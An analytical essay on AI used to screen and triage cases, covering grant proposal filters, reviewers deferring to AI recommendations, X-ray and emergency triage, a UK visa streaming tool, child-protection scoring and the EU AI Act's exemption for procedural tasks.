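The foundation can find out which parts of a proposal count against it by rerunning the models, leaving out one section each time. In one example, the proposal did better without its section on ethical and social issues. The researcher then knows which section is the problem but not what is wrong with it, and it would be strange to advise deleting a section on ethics.

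The European Research Council's ban on AI assessments of merit covers any that are "explicit or implicit", and a predicted review score is at least implicit. (The ban binds only the council's own reviewers, so it doesn't apply to "la Caixa".)

#### Unusual proposals

A filter that compares proposals with past ones is most likely to go wrong on those with few precedents, which may be bad or may be the first good ones of their kind. Both funded projects that the reviewers discarded in the trial looked very different from what the programme normally funds. The experts had also disagreed about the one the AI flagged, because some thought its impact would be too local.

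The foundation told the reviewers that the AI might flag innovative proposals and that it was up to them to recognise the value of these proposals. However, it chose these reviewers partly because they know what kind of project usually wins. That knowledge helps them recognise typical good proposals, which the AI is already unlikely to flag, but it may not help much with unusual ones.

Having two reviewers may protect applicants less than one would expect. If they have similar tastes, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second reviewer helps about as little as a second employer with the same filter.

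A researcher cannot appeal if both reviewers reject their proposal. In 2024, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues called this their major concern and said that the "la Caixa" Foundation should introduce an appeal, partly because the reviewers read the proposals only superficially. The foundation's rules for its 2026 call still allow no appeal against dismissal at the eligibility stage.

### How the AI's advice changes people's judgement

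The reviewers in the trial also worried that knowing an algorithm had already marked the proposals for removal might put them in a negative frame of mind. The foundation agreed that people have an incentive to go along with the AI, since nobody asks them to justify agreeing with it. It tries to counter this by reminding reviewers that discarding a good proposal is a worse mistake than sending a weak one to the experts. But it didn't want to hide the AI's recommendations, because reviewers would then have to assess each proposal properly, which would defeat the purpose of a quick check.

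An experiment at MIT Solve, which funds social ventures, shows how strong this pull can be. Lane and colleagues randomly selected 48 of the 531 applications to a 2024 competition on health equity. They recruited 228 screeners, including 72 staff, judges and others connected with MIT Solve and 156 students and recent graduates. Each screener decided whether applications should pass to the next stage, with a two-and-a-half-minute countdown for each one.

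The screeners sometimes worked alone, sometimes saw GPT-4's recommendation, and sometimes saw the recommendation with a short explanation. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so differences between them show the effect of the advice. GPT-4 recommended passing only 20 of the 48 applications. The table shows how often the screeners passed applications, broken down by GPT-4's recommendation.

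| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed without AI | Passed with AI, no explanation | Passed with AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 76% | 56% | 45% |

The screeners' decisions shifted towards the AI's recommendations in every case, most of all when it recommended rejection. They passed 68% of all applications without AI, 62% when it gave only recommendations and 57% when it also gave explanations. Experts followed the advice about as much as the students did. A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3,002 decisions and found that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject.

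This stronger pull towards rejection arises partly because more screeners would have disagreed with GPT-4's recommendations to fail than with its recommendations to pass. When GPT-4 recommended a pass, 78% of screeners would have passed the application anyway, and the advice persuaded about half of the other 22%. When GPT-4 recommended failure on a subjective criterion, 76% would have disagreed, and the advice persuaded about a quarter of those without an explanation and two fifths with one. More applicants therefore lost their place, even though individual screeners weren't necessarily easier to persuade to reject.

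On subjective criteria, where the AI's judgement was most open to question, its explanations made screeners about 12 percentage points more likely to follow a recommendation to reject. They made no clear difference on objective criteria. A language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any verdict, and that reason may not describe how it reached the verdict. With two and a half minutes per application, screeners may have accepted plausible explanations without checking them.

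#### Is deferring to the AI a mistake?

If the AI judges better than a hurried person, people should defer to it more, and the study provides some evidence that it does judge better. In the later version of the study, both groups with AI outperformed the screeners who worked alone. In the earlier version, only the group without explanations chose applications that outside judges rated more highly. The explanations increased agreement with the AI but didn't improve the choices further, and the researchers warn that explanations may lead people to reject more of the unconventional ideas that have high potential.

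This result is good news for MIT Solve, but it gives premise 3 little support, because the premise requires people to disagree with the AI when it is wrong. A group can choose better on average by following the AI's good advice, even if it also follows the bad advice. The AI would then have improved the selection by having more influence over it, whereas the restriction is meant to reduce that influence.

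The experiment probably overstates how much people would defer at "la Caixa", where reviewers have no reason to fear a wasted review and a single doubt is enough to keep a proposal in. Many screeners at MIT Solve still overruled the AI. Even with explanations, 45% passed applications that it recommended failing on subjective grounds. On objective criteria, screeners who had explanations and clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule a recommendation to reject. They may have found more mistakes because they looked harder, or looked harder because they already disagreed.

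Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, avoided some of this influence by running its normal review first. According to Stanford University's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, decision-makers saw AI reports only after that review, before they settled the final shortlist. The reports helped with marginal proposals and included points that reviewers had missed. But this approach saves no time on the first reading, and saving that time is usually why funders want a filter.

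### Rejections that nobody reviews

After the experiment, MIT Solve built its own tool and used it in its annual competitions. The tool estimates how likely an application is to advance, then sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide only the "To Review" applications. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes the results of the first year.

Staff audited 80 of the automatic decisions to check their reliability and agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have failed, which takes the next reviewers some time but doesn't harm any applicant. In the other two, the tool had failed an application that staff passed. On a second look, staff decided the tool had been right about one. It had been wrong about the other, but they didn't think that application would have reached the semi-final.

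The audit found one mistaken rejection and no lost semi-finalists. That is reassuring, but 80 decisions is a small sample, and only some of them were rejections. If half were, one error in 40 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. MIT Solve gets thousands of applications a year, so ruling out a substantial number of wrongful rejections would take a larger audit.

The tool's reasons were less reliable than its decisions. In 53% of cases where staff and the tool agreed that an application should fail, staff still thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong. They judged 63% of its written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. This is a little worrying because explanations made people in the experiment more likely to accept a rejection, and a good share of explanations aren't accurate.

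Staff rejected most of the "To Review" cases too, from 59% in the economic prosperity competition to 73% in the health competition. Only 3% of these cases reached the semi-final. MIT Solve is therefore considering new thresholds that would filter out more of the weaker applications automatically. That would save work and apparently exclude few semi-finalists, but people would also review fewer of the doubtful cases that they might have advanced.

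#### CRANE

A British funding call provides an example with no step for restoring proposals that AI screens out. CRANE is a network of cybersecurity researchers funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. In June 2026 it invited proposals for small projects, with about £580,000 to award. CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI in the "initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would make the "final ranking decisions".

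An applicant could easily have taken the promise about the panel to mean that a person would read her proposal. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half the proposals before anyone had looked at them. The promise didn't prevent this, because a panel can make every final ranking decision and still see only half of the proposals.

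Researchers objected, and in October CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). People intervened only after the rejections had become a public controversy. A funder that rejected only a few proposals this way, or never mentioned the AI, might not have faced protest.

UKRI's plans for its own grants are more cautious. From October 2026, it is testing a first triage in which staff, not AI, reject weak applications early. Its first trial of AI will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. Like the "la Caixa" trial, this can reveal mistakes without causing anyone to lose a grant.

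### How much there is to rescue

The reviewers at "la Caixa" had about a hundred flagged proposals to look at, and very few were good enough to fund. A less accurate filter would make the reviewers' job much harder.

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on 959 proposals to a national funding programme in India. A screening committee had already chosen 323 of them for expert review. Each filter checked whether a proposal's stated objectives fitted the programme's priorities, which favoured policy research over technology. This is closer to an eligibility check than the "la Caixa" prediction is, though deciding whether a project fits a theme still takes some interpretation.

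One filter searched for keywords from lists the researchers wrote by hand. The other was a large language model that produced a yes or no.

| | Keywords | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's choices kept | 255 | 148 |
| Committee's choices lost | 68 | 175 |
| Recall | 78.9% | 45.8% |
| Committee's rejects let through | 115 | 96 |
| Overall accuracy | 80.9% | 71.7% |

The language model rejected more than half of the proposals the committee kept. Its overall accuracy of 72% is misleading because the committee rejected two thirds of the proposals, so rejecting every proposal would have been 66% accurate.

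These figures are a poor guide to what language models can do in general. The paper doesn't name the model. To make the filter stricter, the researchers also added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases, and they don't report how many of the 175 losses came from those rules. A good model given the full proposal and a more lenient instruction might do much better. The keyword lists may also have had an advantage, since the researchers wrote them for this programme and describe no separate test on new proposals.

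The recall figures don't measure wrongful rejection either. The benchmark is the committee's choice of proposals for expert review, and the experts presumably turned down many of those later. A filter that kept 46% of the committee's choices might have kept a larger or smaller share of the eventual winners. The committee could also have made mistakes, so a filter that disagreed with it may sometimes have been right.

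The study didn't include a step for reviewers to restore removed proposals, but its figures can be used to estimate the work involved. The language model marked 715 of the 959 proposals for removal. To recover the committee's choices, reviewers would have had to read all 715 and pick out 175, about one in four. That is three quarters of the original screening, with every proposal already marked for removal by the model. With the keyword filter, they would have had to read 589 proposals to find 68. With either tool, a funder would save little work if it had reviewers check the removed proposals carefully, so it would be tempted not to.

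Pre-screening with a better-documented model would also remove some strong proposals. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI scores could help identify the weakest British proposals for quick rejection, even though they correlate too weakly with experts' scores to replace a final panel. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores. If a funder used that model to reject the lowest-scoring fifth of proposals, and the scores were normally distributed, it would reject roughly 9% of the proposals that reviewers would have put in their top tenth, unless someone restored them. Rejecting a fifth of proposals at random would remove 20% of that top tenth.

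### When rejections become training data

A mistaken rejection normally affects one applicant in one round, but retraining can make it affect later rounds too. The "la Caixa" Foundation plans to retrain its models every year on the latest proposals. It intends to count the proposals that the filter removed as examples of the bottom group, even though they have no expert scores.

Suppose the AI flags ten proposals for research in rural clinics, mainly because the programme has rarely funded such research, and the reviewers confirm eight of the removals. The next models are then trained on eight more rural-clinic proposals labelled as bad, although no expert ever scored them. They have that label because the previous models flagged them and two reviewers with little time didn't object. The new models will be more likely to flag similar proposals, and the past rejections will make those flags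 look correct.

Several things limit this effect. The proposals that reviewers rescue get expert scores, which can correct the models. The removed proposals are also a small part of the data. In 2023, 63 were removed and 430 went on to the experts. People also check the training data before the foundation uses it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recognise that the models could amplify old biases with each round of retraining, but they do not report measuring this. A study before the trial found no sign of systematic bias, for example by gender or geography, in the programme's past decisions.

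If the removed proposals were left out of the training data instead, the data would include fewer weak proposals every year, and the models might get worse at recognising them. The safest solution would be to have experts score some of the removed proposals, but that would use up time the filter was supposed to save.

Funders can create the same loop without AI. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares a project on news systems in a language with few speakers to one on English, where the data and methods already exist. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible. But if panels always prefer the project that is ready to start, the smaller language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. An AI trained on those panels' decisions would learn the same preference and apply it before any panel could make an exception.

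#### Proposals written with AI

The same mechanism could favour applicants who write with AI. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) describes a study of proposals to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win funding, and their ideas tended to resemble those that had won before.

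That study is about who won grants and doesn't test whether AI screeners favor AI-written text, but it gives a reason to expect that some would. A filter like the one at "la Caixa" flags proposals that don't resemble past successful ones. If writing with AI makes a proposal more like those, the filter should flag it less often, even if the science is no better. Retraining on recent winners would then strengthen the effect, because more of those winners would have used AI.

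AI writing could also make such filters less useful. In *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, Bulla and Mikula (2026) report that only about 5% of proposals for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships now score below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years. They argue that AI has separated a proposal's form from its scientific substance, so almost everyone can now produce something that reads well. The share of proposals that the "la Caixa" filter flagged also fell, from 21% in 2022 to 17% in 2025, though changes in the models or their thresholds could explain that just as well.

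If proposals for weak science no longer read as weak, a filter trained on older proposals will let more of them through. The proposals it still flags may increasingly come from researchers who wrote without AI or whose idea has no close precedent. A reviewer with a few minutes for each proposal would have to notice that it was flagged for one of these reasons.

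## Triage: how ordering cases changes their outcomes

Triage would seem to avoid these problems because, at least formally, it only sorts cases and rejects none. Premise 4 is that cases that pass a check reach the decider unaffected by it. If that is true, how AI sorts them shouldn't matter much, since each will get the same hearing when its turn comes.

Sorting can still change outcomes in three ways. First, delay does harm. A visa to attend a sister's wedding is no use if it arrives after the wedding, and a tumour can grow while an X-ray waits for a radiologist. Second, a low rank can become a refusal if staff lack the capacity to reach the bottom of the list. Third, a label can change how closely the next person looks. An officer may read a file marked "high risk" more sceptically than one marked "low risk", even if the papers inside are the same.

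### A queue that never reaches the bottom

In an invented example, an office receives 120 cases a week and can handle 100. AI ranks them by urgency, and staff start at the top, leaving 20 cases at the end of the first week. Another 120 arrive the next week, and if the mix is the same, 100 of them rank above the leftovers. Staff handle those 100 and leave another 20. After a year the backlog is 1,040 cases, and some have waited the whole year although nobody rejected them.

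If staff took cases in order of arrival, the backlog would be just as long, but everyone would share the delay. Someone who applied at the end of the year would wait about ten weeks and then get an answer. So the ranking determines who suffers from the shortage. It is better than order of arrival if the 20 cases at the bottom each week really are the least important.

Suppose six of each week's cases are serious and the AI ranks one of them in the bottom 20. If cases were handled in order of arrival, the person who filed it would wait at most ten weeks during the first year. Under the ranking, she never gets an answer. If her case had been rejected, she would at least have received a letter and could have appealed.

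Child protection agencies in the United States face a shortage like this because they can't visit every family reported to them. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a Colorado county where staff sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. Some of the other families got a lighter service, such as a voluntary visit, but the rest got no contact and often never learned that anyone had reported them.

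### Chest X-rays: a tool that only reorders

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial that largely isolated the effect of case order. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested at five hospital groups. On randomly chosen days, AI moved suspicious X-rays up the reporting list. On the other days, it left the order unchanged, but staff could still see its findings. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people.

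| Median time from X-ray to | Without AI ordering | With AI ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 73 days | 76 days |

Reports arrived 13 hours sooner, but the later steps did not speed up by a statistically significant amount. Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the capacity to report suspicious X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. National guidance recommends a CT scan on the day of the X-ray, but only 172 patients had one that day.

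Some of the same researchers had earlier tried a more thorough change, in which radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results straight for a CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Reading a patient's X-ray sooner helps little if the patient then joins the back of the queue for a CT scan.

The AI trial's results fit Premise 4 fairly well, since the tool reordered tens of thousands of X-rays and patients' outcomes hardly changed. The estimate is imprecise, though, and AI ordering could have made diagnosis up to 17% faster or 16% slower. Staff also worked through the whole list within days, unlike in the invented office, so a low rank did a patient little harm.

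Any such ordering also moves some sick people back in the queue. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a test at seven hospital groups in Greater Manchester, where the AI ran without affecting care. The best rule would have prioritised 95.9% of 1,282 lung cancer cases with visible abnormalities. The other 53 or so would have waited behind less urgent X-rays, including about a fifth of those from people without lung cancer.

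### Emergency departments

Delay matters more in an emergency department, where a nurse has to decide within minutes who can safely wait. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than she is. Over-triage is the opposite mistake, and it can harm other patients by crowding the department, according to *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*.

There is little evidence on whether AI triage makes emergency patients better off. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2025), a systematic review, included only six studies, with between 146 and 22,272 patients each. Most were observational studies, evaluations at a single point in time, or trials of systems still in development.

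*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three ways of sorting 18,000 adults over 23 days at a busy public hospital in Istanbul. Nurses used an AI system called Infermedica for 6,000 of them and two standard methods for the rest. Complications occurred in 4.4% of the AI group and 10.3% of the group sorted with the Manchester Triage System, a widely used set of flowcharts. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower in the AI group.

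These differences look too large to accept without question. The study left out patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment, the group for whom a few minutes should matter most. It also left out people who came back during the study or moved to another hospital. Nobody could have known who these people would be when they arrived, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. Boğa acknowledges that the study doesn't firmly establish that the AI caused the improvement.

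Figures on under-triage are easier to find for primary care, where AI tools advise people whether to see a doctor or go to hospital. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, another systematic review, gives under-triage rates from 2% (9 of 581 assessments) to 17% (151 of 877). The lowest rate may partly reflect a narrower definition of under-triage. Over-triage ranged from 8% to 29%. None of the studies attributed a serious adverse event to AI triage, and one reported that patients reached appropriate care sooner during a surge of COVID-19. But most samples were small, and a few hundred assessments could easily miss a rare serious adverse event.

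### Skin lesions: a tool that can end a case

The chest X-ray tool changed when a person would look at a case, but some medical AI can also determine whether anyone looks. DERM, which assesses photographs of suspicious skin lesions, can recommend discharging a patient, and British policy now allows hospitals to act on that recommendation without human review.

Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital in north-west England, where a dermatologist still checked every discharge that the AI proposed. Dermatologists remotely reviewed 311 lesions that the AI had diagnosed. They discharged 231 and called the patients in to examine the other 80. Biopsies found cancer in four lesions that the AI had judged benign. One was a squamous cell carcinoma,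 which can spread, and three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely do.

The AI labelled three other cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as probable actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. These patients still saw a dermatologist because the hospital sent everyone with that label to the clinic. Another hospital might have given them low priority because of the label, and the melanoma could have grown during the wait, even though the AI had discharged no one.

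In the "la Caixa" trial, putting proposals back made no difference to who won a grant, but here putting cases back led to four cancer diagnoses. The review may also have missed some cancers, since nobody biopsied the 231 lesions that both the AI and the reviewer considered harmless.

But the AI did well in other respects. Among biopsied lesions, it classified 95% of the cancers as cancer, while dermatologists gave cancer as their first diagnosis for 89%. The dermatologists were still suspicious enough of the other 11% to order biopsies. Together, the AI and the remote reviewers also avoided in-person appointments for 274 lesions (22%), which left more appointments for other patients.

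It is hard to keep both missed cancers and false alarms low. DermaSensor, a handheld device that American doctors can use to assess lesions, caught 95.5% of cancers in its main trial, according to *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*. But it cleared only 21–33% of the harmless lesions. If a clinic is already full, the extra referrals lengthen the wait for everyone, including patients with cancer. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (2026), which pooled earlier studies, concludes that AI alone performs about as well as examination with a dermatologist's magnifier, but calls for studies at several hospitals before AI triage becomes routine.

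### Red, amber and green visa applications

Labels had a larger role in the "streaming tool" that Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, used for visa applications from 2015 to 2020. Bolt (2017), then the independent inspector of borders and immigration, described how the tool worked in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*.

After a clerk entered an application, the tool went through yes/no questions drawn from data on past immigration abuses. It then rated the application Green, Amber or Red, and an officer decided whether to grant the visa. The figures below are for visit visas at the Croydon office.

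| Rating | Risk | Scrutiny | Decisions expected per officer per day | Refused, January–February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Standard checks | 75 | 3.6% |
| Amber | Medium | Extra checks | 35 | 18.9% |
| Red | High | Extra checks | 25 | 51.4% |

The extra checks could include verifying documents, calling the applicant's employer or interviewing a sponsor in Britain. The targets allowed about six minutes for a Green application and 18 for a Red one. Istanbul also had a "Super Green" category with a target of 100 a day. Officers there averaged 137 decisions a day in late 2016, or just over three minutes per decision.

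Officers refused Red applications 14 times as often as Green ones, but this doesn't show how much the ratings affected their decisions. The tool was supposed to pick out weaker applications, so officers would probably have refused more of the Red ones even without seeing the ratings. The Home Office could have separated the two effects by hiding the ratings from officers for a random sample of applications, but there is no sign that it did.

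The way managers checked decisions gave officers a reason to follow the ratings. Managers mainly reviewed decisions that went against the rating, such as a refused Green or a granted Red. There were over 3,600 of these in two months, and Croydon had only five managers to check them. An officer who agreed with the rating was much less likely to face a review. Bolt warned that the streaming tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", especially for Green applications. When inspectors questioned particular decisions, managers seemed to defend them by citing the rating.

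The Home Office rejected this conclusion in its reply, *HO Response Entry Clearance Operations Croydon and Istanbul* (2017), and denied that streaming determined officers' decisions. Some evidence supported its position. Officers granted nearly half of the Red visit applications. Among applications to settle in Britain, they granted 72% of the Red ones and only 63% of the Amber ones, the reverse of what the labels suggest. However, one manager later told inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue".

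#### The legal challenge

The ratings depended partly on nationality. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, took the Home Office to court with help from Foxglove, a digital rights campaign group. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), they argued that the tool was irrational and discriminated unlawfully under the Equality Act. The charity's barristers said in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) that applicants with "suspect" nationalities got higher risk scores, more sceptical treatment and longer waits.

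The BBC reported that the campaigners also alleged a feedback loop. Visa decision rates helped determine which nationalities were on the suspect list, and being on the list made a Red rating more likely. If officers look harder at applicants from one country because of their Red ratings, and so find more reasons to refuse them, the country's refusal rate goes up, which seems to justify keeping it on the list.

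The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before any court had ruled on it. The department said it had already "been reviewing how the visa application streaming tool operates", according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). Computer Weekly reported that the department promised a redesign by the end of October that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality.

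The streaming tool didn't use AI, and neither does its replacement, as the minister Seema Malhotra told Parliament in a written answer (Malhotra (2024), in *Visas*). Both apply fixed rules. Their history is still relevant because an officer can defer to a Red rating whether it comes from a language model or a list of yes/no questions.

#### What the Home Office uses now

The replacement rates applications as "complex" or "non-complex", which sounds less like a verdict on the applicant. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023) sets out three steps:

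1. The system looks for matches with known fraud data or with risk profiles, which are combinations of details that the Home Office links to past abuse. A match makes the application complex and brings closer scrutiny, often extra checks.
2. If there is no match, it looks for a single strong indicator. Previous travel that complied with British immigration law can make an application non-complex, and a criminal record can make it complex.
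3. If that doesn't settle the matter, the system looks for nine weaker signs in the applicant's favour. An application with at least three, including one that officials can easily verify, is non-complex, and any other is complex.

A risk profile can still include nationality if a minister has authorised closer scrutiny of that nationality. The Home Office has since introduced similar routing for student visas (*Complexity application routing solution: study*, 2023) and family reunion (*Complexity application routing solution: Family Reunion (Protection)*, 2025).

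Non-complex applications normally go to junior staff, who may grant a visa but not refuse one. If they have doubts, they must pass the application to a more senior officer. Two people therefore usually read a non-complex application before it can be refused, while a complex application goes straight to someone who can refuse it.

Routing also affects how long people wait. In *An inspection of visit visa operations*, Neal (2023) analysed 6,280 applications that arrived on one day in November 2022. Staff decided 92% of the non-complex applications within the standard 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones and 30% of those that junior staff had passed on. Everyone had paid the same fee. In a smaller sample, non-complex applicants got a decision on day eight on average and complex applicants on day 19. At those averages, a complex applicant with a wedding to attend on day 15 would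 have missed it, even if the officer eventually granted the visa.

Whether the new label influences the decision itself is less clear. Neal's inspectors sampled 100 applications and found no evidence of such influence in 81. In the other 19, the officer had written that they took the routing into account, but staff explained that this was a standard phrase. Several officers said they ignored the routing. They may well have believed this, but people often don't notice what has influenced them, and the inspectors had no applications without a label for comparison. (AI now affects what some other Home Office staff read. Since April 2026 the department has fully deployed a tool that summarises asylum interviews for caseworkers, according to the Open Rights Group.)

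### When influence helps

Colorado's child protection workers took part in a randomised comparison of decisions with and without an algorithm. The Home Office never had such a comparison. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers went through new reports of possible abuse or neglect, with a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. For a random half of families, they could look up the algorithm's score for each child, from 1 to 20.

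The score estimated how likely the authorities were to take the child into foster care within two years. It came from a fairly simple statistical model, which relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. The model had no information about the new allegation, and the teams were free to ignore its scores. Their notes show that they looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

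Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children through hospital records. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the scores. An index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. That is about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who didn't.

The result for the index is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the result for injuries falls slightly short of the usual threshold (p = 0.068). The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the way they combined them. The trial was also run in one mostly white county, so another trial might well find a smaller effect. Still, all six measures moved in the right direction, and few studies of such tools measure what happened to people afterwards.

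Investigations shifted towards children who later turned up in hospital with signs of harm, and away from healthier ones. The teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed and on the caller's current allegations. The meeting notes fit this explanation but don't prove it.

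The score seems to have changed which children got help, but an auditor who checked how often the teams followed it would have concluded that it did almost nothing. The number of investigations wouldn't have revealed its influence either. Reviewers' deference to AI flags, as in the MIT Solve experiment, is therefore only one way AI can influence outcomes.

The scores may also have reduced unfair scrutiny. Without them, Black children with below-average risk scores were about 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, but the rates were about the same when the scores were used. The size of this change is very uncertain because the whole trial included only 170 Black children.

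This trial gives defenders of the restriction a good argument for leaving the decision to people. Grimon and Mills estimate that simply investigating the children with the highest scores would have worked less well than letting people decide after seeing the scores. But the trial doesn't support premise 4, because the benefit came from changing how people saw the cases.

### Compared with what?

AI triage can look bad compared with having an expert promptly give every case full attention, but few institutions can offer that. Without AI, institutions usually take cases in order of arrival or have busy people sort them.

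Taking cases in order of arrival is simple and hard to manipulate, but it isn't neutral. It favours people who hear about a scheme early or can fill in forms quickly, and in an emergency department it would put a patient with a sprained ankle ahead of one who arrived later with a heart attack. Staff who sort cases by hand also make mistakes. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been named in an earlier report that nobody investigated. Some of those reports probably gave little cause for concern, but hurried staff very likely misjudged others.

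AI may also shorten the queue, which would reduce the harm from a low rank. The review *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* cites several studies in which AI did some of the triage work and left staff more time for patients, though the review didn't measure how well the tools performed. If AI saved the invented office enough time to handle 120 cases a week from the start, there would be no backlog, and even a badly ranked case would get an answer within the week.

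Where the shortage remains, the clerk and the AI should be compared by whom they leave at the bottom. Suppose a hurried clerk would leave two of the week's six serious cases in the bottom 20, and the AI would leave one. The AI is clearly better, and the office should probably use it, but the person it leaves there might be someone the clerk would have put at the top.

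## How the law separates procedural checks from decisions

Regulators have to settle when checking or sorting a case counts as deciding it, because a decision usually brings duties that a clerical step doesn't. Under the EU's AI Act, this depends mainly on the AI's purpose and on how close its task comes to the substance of the case. Under the EU's data protection law and most of the American rules, it depends more on how heavily people rely on the output. The same tool can therefore count as making decisions under one approach but not the other.

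### The exemption in the AI Act

The AI Act applies many of its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, public benefits, migration and the courts. A high-risk system is still legal, but its provider, usually the company that develops it, must manage its risks, make sure it is accurate enough and design it so that people can oversee it.

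Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from these duties if its task meets at least one of four conditions:

1. The task is narrow and procedural.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
4. It prepares for an assessment.

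The first and fourth conditions matter most for admissibility checks. A preparatory task comes before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task can also come during it. Recital 53, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, gives sorting documents into categories and detecting duplicates as examples of narrow procedural tasks. Its examples of preparatory tasks include indexing and searching files.

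Lawmakers exempted these tasks because they presumed that AI systems performing them don't "materially influence" decisions. Under Recital 53, this means that the systems have no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of decision-making. The definition puts the argument's first two premises into law, namely that AI can do procedural work without affecting the substance of a decision, and that it can't affect the outcome without affecting the substance.

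### Where the European Commission draws the line

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, apply the exemption to dozens of examples. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final guidelines were due by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted them as of late November.

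| Area | Exempt or outside the high-risk uses | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Visas | Checking files for completeness and format | Assessing whether documents are authentic |
| Courts | Sorting new claims by type | Recommending whether a case is admissible |
| Benefits | Choosing which official should handle an application | Evaluating eligibility, prioritising applications |
| Recruitment | Confirming a professional licence in an official register | Scoring candidates, drawing up shortlists |

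A visa tool may check whether the required fields and documents are present, but it loses the exemption if it gives applicants a risk score, labels documents as more or less useful, hides any of them or suggests what the officer should do next. In a similar example, the Commission says a tool that flags incomplete forms so the office can return them for correction could count as doing a narrow procedural task.

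The exemption for sorting visa files is also narrow. The criteria must be public and objective, and the tool may not determine which procedure an application follows. An AI version of Britain's "complex" and "non-complex" routing would probably fail this test in an EU country, because the route determines whether the first officer to read an application may refuse it.

#### Courts

A tool that sorts new claims into categories such as contract or inheritance cases can be exempt even though it has to read the claims. It loses the exemption if it also recommends whether a case is admissible, unless the recommendation involves "only technical checks". Review by court staff doesn't restore the exemption. The Commission's reasons are that such a recommendation involves a substantive assessment and is too close to the final decision to be mere preparation.

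The draft doesn't define technical checks, but the Commission's examples give some idea of what they are. The Commission regards verifying court fees, electronic signatures and lawyers' powers of attorney as administrative work, which isn't high-risk. It suggests that deciding whether a court has jurisdiction may be a judicial assessment. Courts draw a similar distinction in practice between mechanical and interpretive tests. Deadlines are harder to classify, because counting days is technical but judging whether an appellant has proved a local holiday may not be.

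A European court with a tool like Brazil's VICTOR could probably exempt the part that labels documents. The part that matches an appeal to a decided theme would be much harder to exempt, because the draft classes a system as high-risk if it analyses the facts of a case to find applicable precedents. A tool that only groups cases with similar facts may count as preparatory. If it also suggests wording for the ruling based on earlier outcomes, the whole system is high-risk.

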